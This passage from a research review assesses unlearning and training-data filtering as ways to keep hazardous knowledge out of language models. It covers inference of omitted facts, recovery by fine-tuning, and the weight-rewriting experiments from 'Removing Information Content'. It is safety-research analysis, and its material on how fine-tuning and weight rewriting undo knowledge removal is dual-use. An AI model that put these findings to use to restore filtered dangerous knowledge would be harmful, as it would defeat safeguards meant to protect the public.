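Gradient ascent could remove just the target fact with little other damage. Removing everything that implied it was much harder, since forgetting one fact could require removing more than ten others. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in any of the models. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, where accuracy was 0.77 at a recall of at least 0.8, so the model lost roughly 160 unrelated facts in forgetting one relationship. Even a recall of 0.8 may not be enough, because someone can still deduce the target if a single set of facts that implies it survives.

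### Searching for paths and cutting them

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, published a method in September 2026 that looks for these routes in the model itself. Their example is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from the fact that they have the same parents. The method, DUMIC, has three stages:

1. Starting from Ron, it asks the model for related people and facts and builds chains that lead to Ginny. It also uses the Jacobian lens to find names that are present in the hidden states but missing from the answers.
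2. Another language model discards chains that do not support the target, and a multiple-choice test discards those containing facts the model does not know.
3. It chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain, counting the model's confidence in each fact as the cost of removing it. An ordinary unlearning method then removes these facts together with the target.

For example, suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that he is Ginny's father, 0.95 that Molly is Ron's mother, and 0.8 that she is Ginny's mother. The cut with the lowest total confidence, 1.5, removes the two facts about Ginny's parents and keeps the two about Ron's.

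The team tested the method on 100 Harry Potter facts per model. They scored a chain 1 if the model now got any fact in the chain wrong. Otherwise, they scored it by how far the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact had fallen. They then averaged the scores. These results are for NPO with a retain term. "Nearby facts" is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answered the same way as before.

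| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5 27B: chains broken | Qwen3.5 27B: nearby facts | Gemma 4 31B: chains broken | Gemma 4 31B: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Cutting selectively is clearly better than removing every supporting fact, which nearly wiped out Gemma's knowledge of the surrounding story. But the score of 0.883 reflects the share of chains broken, not the share of targets that are safe. If ten chains lead to a fact and the method breaks nine, the score is 0.9 and the fact is still deducible. The search also missed many chains, finding 1,376 valid ones in Gemma, while a search of a reference map of the novels found 2,794. The average score across five unlearning methods on Qwen fell from 0.99 with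 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a whole subject contains far more than 200 facts.

Some chains of inference that seem broken may also just be suppressed. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that forgotten facts were often easy to recover, sometimes more easily with multi-step questions than with direct ones.

### Whether models make the deduction

A model may know facts that imply another fact without ever drawing the conclusion. Models that write out their reasoning can work through the steps one at a time, so *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning for these models to cover both the reasoning and the final answer. A model can also reach a conclusion without writing out the steps, which *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) calls out-of-context reasoning. For example, a model might immediately name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born.

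Models have quickly become better at combining facts without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions they got 3.9% and 34%, and on four-step questions every model was at or near chance. Gemini's scores are for prompts padded with a count from 1 to 300, which gave the network more computation. Without the padding, it got 46% of the two-step questions right. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly and says there is a small chance that some of it went undetected.

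*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed to combine two facts learned separately in fine-tuning unless they wrote out their reasoning. They could combine facts without doing so when both had appeared in the same document or prompt, or when one came from pretraining. Tests on invented families may therefore understate how readily a model combines facts it learned in pretraining.

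### Inference from scattered evidence

The supporting facts can be numerous and implicit. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether a model could infer a fact that its developer had removed from the training text, using only indirect hints. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names, such as "City 50337". Each distance was slightly inaccurate, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance places City 50337 somewhere on a circle, so identifying it as Paris requires combining several.

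The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. When asked to pick a typical local food from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%. The models probably inferred the cities during training, because putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them essentially failed.

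In other tests, models learned arithmetic functions from examples that each showed one input and its output, and could then write definitions of most of the simple functions. They also learned how biased a coin was from individual tosses. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The team could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them.

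It is less clear how much this threatens filtering. The models were trained on about 5,000 examples for each city, all on the same subject, whereas the hints that a filter misses would be sparse and mixed with unrelated text. The models also already had extensive knowledge of Paris and only had to connect it to another name. A model trained without a subject would have no such knowledge to match the hints to. The experiments with functions are a better analogy, because the models had to build a definition from general skills. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that dangerous knowledge would require.

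Later work extends the result, but not to subjects filtered out of the training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained only on making risky choices could report that they were risky. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given activity. The models recovered some of the correct answers exactly, even though those answers dated from after their knowledge cutoffs. They recovered more when more of the facts in their training set appeared only once.

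### Closed book and open book

A model doesn't need to infer a fact that is in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this case with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The team asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy with it. The model being tested saw only the question in the closed-book version, and also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

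Given the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. The filtered models lacked facts about the subject, but they could still find the answer in a passage, a skill they could learn from text on any subject. Filtered models that also had Circuit Breaking were less likely to answer correctly, even though the abstract contained the answer, because Circuit Breaking disrupts the processing of text on the subject.

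The open-book test measures reading more than expertise, because the team designed the questions to be trivial to answer with the abstract. A model trained without a subject could match a phrase in the question to one in the abstract, even though it may not understand the subject's terms. The medically filtered model, for example, classed bone cysts as bacteria. Using a stack of papers to plan an experiment or find out why one failed would require background knowledge that no single abstract contains.

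Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this weakness is unavoidable. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger, which is a big, striped cat. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about it. This works even if the model never trained on any text about tigers, so better unlearning cannot prevent it. They conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. The argument is convincing for a one-line definition, but for a whole subject the user has to find and supply much more.

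*Deep Ignorance* similarly argues that a model adds little by finding information online, because the user could have found it without the model. That seems too strong for beginners, who may need help understanding the search results. The paper also argues that companies that keep their weights private have an advantage, because they could train a model without data on a subject and connect it to a database on that subject only for users they trust.

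### Whether better reasoning defeats omission

These results suggest an argument that leaving facts out of the training data will work less well as models improve:

1. Filtering removes statements of a fact but leaves other knowledge from which it follows.
2. Models that reason better can derive more of the missing facts.
3. Developers can't remove the supporting knowledge too without losing much that they want to keep.

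There is good evidence, at least for family relationships and fictional characters, that supporting knowledge remains after unlearning and that removing it has significant drawbacks. Filters that remove whole documents may do better than unlearning because they also discard much of the surrounding text. Mathematics is the clearest case of better reasoning supplying missing knowledge. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Filtering the training data could not have removed that result, because nobody had written it down.

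Many facts do not follow from anything else, so a model cannot infer them. Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary ones, which a model has to observe. Anyone who understands decimals can see that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, but no rule implies that *The Shining* came out in 1977. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) relies on this distinction when it tests models trained on historical text with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It treats a correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff as a sign that later text leaked into the training data. Extra reasoning recovered few of the rare facts that Aijaz and colleagues tested, as one would expect if most of them were arbitrary.

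The reply protects names and dates better than measured values. A model that knows the melting points of similar compounds can estimate a missing one, although it can't deduce the exact figure. Uzunoglu and colleagues call such partly inferable statements the frontier. If each statement there has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data, then on average

α/(1 − α) ≤ (true statements generated) / (false statements generated) ≤ β/(1 − β)

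When α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, a model that guesses on the frontier makes between one and nine false statements for every true one. Better reasoning can't improve these odds, because α and β depend on what the training data imply. A user would need a laboratory to find the one candidate in ten that works.

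## Whether ignorance can be made robust

Anyone who has a model's weights can teach it a subject it lacks, given suitable text and enough computing power. Ignorance can't be made permanent, so its robustness has to be a matter of recovery cost, the number of fine-tuning tokens or steps needed to bring the model to a stated level on the subject. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* writes this as a recovery time,

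τ = the smallest t for which L(θₜ) ≤ ε

where θₜ stands for the weights after t fine-tuning steps, L for the loss on the subject, and ε for the loss that counts as recovery. The value of τ depends on how someone fine-tunes the model, including the optimiser, the learning rate and the choice of weights to train. To promise a minimum, a developer would need the τ of the fastest possible method. Experiments can only give the fastest one that somebody has tried.

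### How slow is slow enough

The least demanding standard for robustness is that the model still does worse than the unfiltered model after some fine-tuning on the subject. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still did worse after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Unlearned models can meet this standard too, but often for only a few dozen steps.

By the stricter, dispositional definition, a model is ignorant of a subject if it relearns it no faster than a retain-only model. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) aims for this standard with a method that changes each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. When the unlearned models were retrained on a tenth of the forget set, the version based on NPO stayed close to the retain-only model throughout, though the test was short.

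A model trained on perfectly filtered data is a retain-only model, so it meets this standard even if it can learn the subject with little training. The standard shows whether a method has left any knowledge of the subject in the weights, but not how much training the model would need to regain it.

The strictest standard requires the model to learn the subject more slowly than a model trained only on the retain data would. Missing knowledge alone can't produce this, so the developer has to add an obstacle to learning, as DETER does with gradient ascent during pretraining.

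### The argument from information

Many researchers expect filtering to be more robust than unlearning because of an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppressing a subject leaves information about it in the weights.
2. Removing the subject, or never teaching it, leaves no such information.
3. Without the information, recovery must be slow.

There is good evidence for the first premise, since suppressed facts return after training on unrelated facts. The second is true of filtering if the filter catches everything. *Removing Information Content* gives simple mathematical counterexamples to the third, in which the amount of information does not determine the recovery time.

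One of its models has a single weight θ, which is also its output. The fact to learn is a number Y, either +1 or −1, and the loss is ½(θ − Y)². Suppose the weight starts at 0 and training takes 20 steps, each of which moves it a tenth of the way towards the current example's label. One example states the fact and the other 19 have the label 0. If the fact comes at position i, counting from 0, the final weight is

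θ = 0.1 × 0.9^(19 − i) × Y

Fine-tuning then trains on the fact repeatedly, also with a step size of 0.1, until the loss is at most 0.01. Each fine-tuning step multiplies the loss by 0.9², or 0.81.

| When the model saw the fact | Weight after training | Loss on the fact | Steps to recover | Does the weight reveal the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.500 | 19 | No |
| First | ±0.0135 | 0.487 | 19 | Yes, by its sign |
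| Last | ±0.1 | 0.405 | 18 | Yes, by its sign |

In this example, recovery time depends on how far the weight is from the right answer. A model that saw the fact first still holds it exactly, but takes as long to recover as one that never saw it, because the later examples have pulled the weight back towards 0. A model that saw the fact last holds the same information and recovers one step sooner.

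Training order matters in real networks too. The same team trained a 160-million-parameter model with a block of one task inserted at different points, and recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in networks that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on a version with some rules deleted. The longer they trained on that version, the longer they took to relearn the deleted rules.

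These results show that information can be present while recovery is slow. Refuting the third premise requires the opposite case, where the information is absent and recovery is fast, and the paper gives an example. Let the input X be +1 or −1, let the right answer be X itself, and let the model output aX. When a is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. One gradient step of size 1 sets a to 1, which makes the model right on every input.

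So the third premise is false as a general rule, but this model only has to learn to copy its input, which already contains the answer. By contrast, if the weights hold no information about whether an organisation dates from 1948 or 1949, no amount of training on other facts will supply the year. Recovering an arbitrary fact therefore requires the right data, but it may not take many steps once the data are available.

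Two models can contain the same information and behave identically, yet differ in whether training can correct them. Suppose a model's output is abX, where X is the input and a and b are weights. If a is 0 and b is 1, the output is always 0, and one gradient step fixes it. If both weights are 0, the output is the same, but gradient descent never changes either weight, because moving one alone leaves the product at 0. The second model's resistance is still fragile, since any small change to b would end it.

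### Rewriting the *Deep Ignorance* models

A transformer's weights can be rewritten without changing any of its outputs. But fine-tuning adjusts the individual weights, so it may work faster on one version than on another. *Removing Information Content* used this to re-examine the strong-filter and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. It fine-tuned each model for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio questions, held out 100 others for testing, and repeated each run three times.

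| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model closed the gap completely on the training questions. The paper concludes that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is "simply" an artefact of how the weights are written, and that filtering itself may add little or no resistance.

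That conclusion is too strong. Accuracy on the training questions partly measures how well a model memorises them, so the held-out questions are the better test. The gap on those questions shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0. With only 100 questions, a six-point gap could be chance, but the result also doesn't show that the true gap is zero.

The comparison also favours the filtered model, because the team reports no version of the unfiltered model rewritten to learn faster. By the paper's own reasoning, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each, and the gap could widen again if the unfiltered model also sped up. The team used only plain gradient descent, and the paper acknowledges that other optimisers need their own analysis.

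It is also unclear how much biology the models learned in these runs. The team tested them on the full WMDP-Bio set, where always choosing the longest option scores about as well as the filtered model did after fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from better guessing.

The experiment does show that differences in recovery speed can come from the form of the weights as well as their content. This weakens the evidence from fine-tuning on biology papers. It matters less for fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which revived knowledge only in the models with Circuit Breaking, because rewriting the weights can't supply facts that neither the weights nor the new text contain. According to the paper's discussion section, which is more carefully worded than its introduction, the result limits what one can certify but does not bear on whether filtering is useful.

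Rewriting a model's weights may be a greater threat to methods that aim to make the model learn a subject more slowly than an ignorant model would. In a smaller experiment, the team made a tiny language model unlearn how to tell two kinds of news story apart. The model then took about 252 steps to relearn the task, compared with 75 for a model that had never trained on it, so by this measure unlearning was more robust than real ignorance. But rewriting the weights of one unlearned model cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25. This was a single run, and the never-trained model was much worse at classifying the other stories, so the comparison is rough. Still, the result shows that an obstacle to learning can disappear without any new data. Glarou and Jaggi did not test every kind of modification, so it is unclear how much of DETER's advantage over filtering would remain after the weights were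 rewritten.

### What a model learns without being taught

The information argument also assumes that a filtered model starts from nothing. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested how far that is true. In one experiment, they trained models on chess games but left out the training signal for every reply to a check. They later restored the signal and measured how many tokens these models needed to learn to respond legally to checks, compared with a new model with random weights.

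Part of the argument held up well. Models that had never trained on these replies needed 5–20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it, starting from the same level of performance. Models unlearned by gradient ascent recovered most of the skill within 12 steps of training on other chess positions, while models that had never been taught it hardly changed.

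Even so, the never-taught models learned to answer checks very quickly. Starting from the end of their training, they needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model would need, or 3.1–7.5% counting preparatory steps that contained none of the missing replies. To find out why, Marosi and Antal made a control rule by shuffling the move labels. New models learned the true and shuffled rules equally fast, but the never-taught models needed 2.4–16 times as many tokens for the shuffled rule as for the true one. They had evidently learned much of how to answer a check from the rest of the game.

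Replies to check were still in those models' training input, although the models were not trained to predict them. Other models were trained only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's actual move above every other legal reply in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all games. The models trained without checks still gave too much probability to illegal moves, but they ranked the legal ones nearly as well.

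Some of this is to be expected with chess, because its rules are closely connected, but a country's capital looks more arbitrary. The two researchers withheld the training signal for capitals from two 7-billion-parameter models, then restored it at various points. At successive points late in training, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens a new model needed to learn the capitals, and the other needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. From the final point, the first model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a shuffled list of capitals as to learn the real one, so it had already picked up something about the real capitals. This may be because their names stayed in the text it read, as they do in loss masking.

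These results suggest that a retain-only model becomes easier to teach as its general ability improves. If so, a method could keep meeting the standard that a model learn the subject as slowly as one never trained on it, while providing less and less protection.

A low test score is a poor predictor of how easily a model will learn the skill it lacks. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that all scored near the floor on a withheld skill. The scores predicted which of the two would learn it with less training only 53% of the time. Predictions were right 85% of the time when based on the performance of a model of the same size that was trained on the missing data and was at the same stage of general progress. In one extreme case, the probability that a model of chemical formulas gave the right symbol rose from 0.0004 before the missing training signal returned to 0.36 two steps later.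 A chance-level score on WMDP-Bio may be an equally poor predictor of how much training a model would need to recover the knowledge.

### Recovery costs compared

Published results differ greatly on how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to recover the missing knowledge. In this table, the share is the number of fine-tuning tokens on the subject divided by the total number of pretraining tokens.

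| Study | Model and subject | Measure | Tokens on the subject | Share | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1.03 billion parameters, medicine | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Yes |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | Same | Same | 2.09 million | 0.010% | Yes |
| Marosi and Antal | 7 billion, the programming language Rust | Share of programs that compile | Not given | About 0.03% | Nearly |
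| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion, biology | Accuracy on questions | 305 million | 0.055% | No |
| *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* | 3 billion, viral proteins | Loss on hidden amino acids | 0.8–1.3 billion | 0.25–0.42% | Yes |
| Shilov and colleagues, strict filter | 254 million, biology | Loss on Wikipedia articles | 92 million | 2.5% | Yes |

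The protein token counts are estimated from the reported computation, and the Rust share is also an estimate. Marosi and Antal continued training on ordinary text equal to 13% of the model's original training tokens, of which only about 0.22% was Rust. By the end, 37% of the filtered model's programs compiled, compared with 41% for an unfiltered model given the same extra training. The amount of text on the filtered subject was similar to that in *Deep Ignorance*, although Marosi and Antal contrast their 13% with that paper's 0.055%.

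The results of Glarou and Jaggi and of *Deep Ignorance* are the hardest to reconcile. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered medical model matched the unfiltered model's loss after further training on 0.0005% as many tokens as were used in its pretraining. The filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* still lagged behind the unfiltered model after further training on about 3,000 times as many tokens, a share of their pretraining total over 100 times larger.

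Model size probably doesn't explain this. Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens to recover than their smaller ones. By that trend and the one Rathi and Radford found, the larger *Deep Ignorance* models should have recovered sooner. The protein models showed the opposite trend, but the share only roughly tripled between 150 million and 3 billion parameters.

The measure probably explains much more. One hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, which can contain only a tiny part of the medical knowledge that a filter removes from 20 billion tokens. The model most likely learned the style and common vocabulary of medical papers. It only had to match the loss of an unfiltered model trained on educational web pages and not adapted to such papers, so learning the style alone could close much of the gap. Before fine-tuning, filtering had raised the loss on medical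 papers by 0.21 but the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27. The two losses may not be on the same scale, but the difference suggests that the papers were the easier test.

However, Shilov and colleagues also measured text loss, and their strictly filtered model needed 2.5% to recover. Their test articles came from Wikipedia, like the rest of the training data, so the model already knew the style and had to learn the biology. A low percentage may therefore result from testing on an unfamiliar kind of text rather than from using text loss itself.

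The subject could account for some of the remaining difference. Medicine overlaps with general biology and everyday writing about health, while WMDP-Bio tests narrower, more technical knowledge. Among the protein models with 650 million parameters, recovery took 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs for one group of viral proteins and at most 0.6 for some others. So the subject alone can change the compute needed for recovery about sevenfold, even with the same model and measure.

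Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate and schedule that restored each model fastest, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used a single learning rate. A more thorough search might have restored the biology models sooner. To separate these explanations, researchers could fine-tune the *Deep Ignorance* models again and track both their accuracy on questions and their loss on unseen biology papers. If the loss recovered long before the accuracy, the choice of measure would be the main reason for the difference.

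### The price of the data

Every figure in the table is for someone who already has suitable text. The protein researchers estimate that the computing for a full fine-tuning run on the filtered biology models costs about $50, but *Deep Ignorance* argues that collecting good data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert help.

The estimate is uncertain. It rests on the total cost of making WMDP, including the test questions, which aren't needed for fine-tuning. The biology papers already existed, but text on a truly dangerous subject could be much harder to obtain. *Deep Ignorance* also points out that researchers don't know how the effort put into a dataset relates to how well it works.

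How hard it is to restore missing knowledge depends on how easily someone can get text on the subject. Medical papers, for example, are free to download, so there is almost no barrier to restoring medical knowledge. Where text is scarce, filtering has an advantage over suppression, because training on unrelated text can restore suppressed facts but can rarely supply missing ones.

It is less clear how much text on a subject a filtered model needs to learn it. Marosi and Antal trained 12 smaller models without documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese. Eleven of them later closed half of the accuracy gap with 1.9–7.5% of the text on the subject that a new model would need. Someone could therefore undo much of a filter's effect with far less text than the filter removed, although closing the rest of the gap takes more.

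The protein researchers suggest controlling access to sensitive data as well as to models. Such controls are more promising because the researchers' models learned little about the missing virus families from data on other families. Restricting data would also limit what someone could put in a prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with both filtering and Circuit Breaking, and none resisted fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer.
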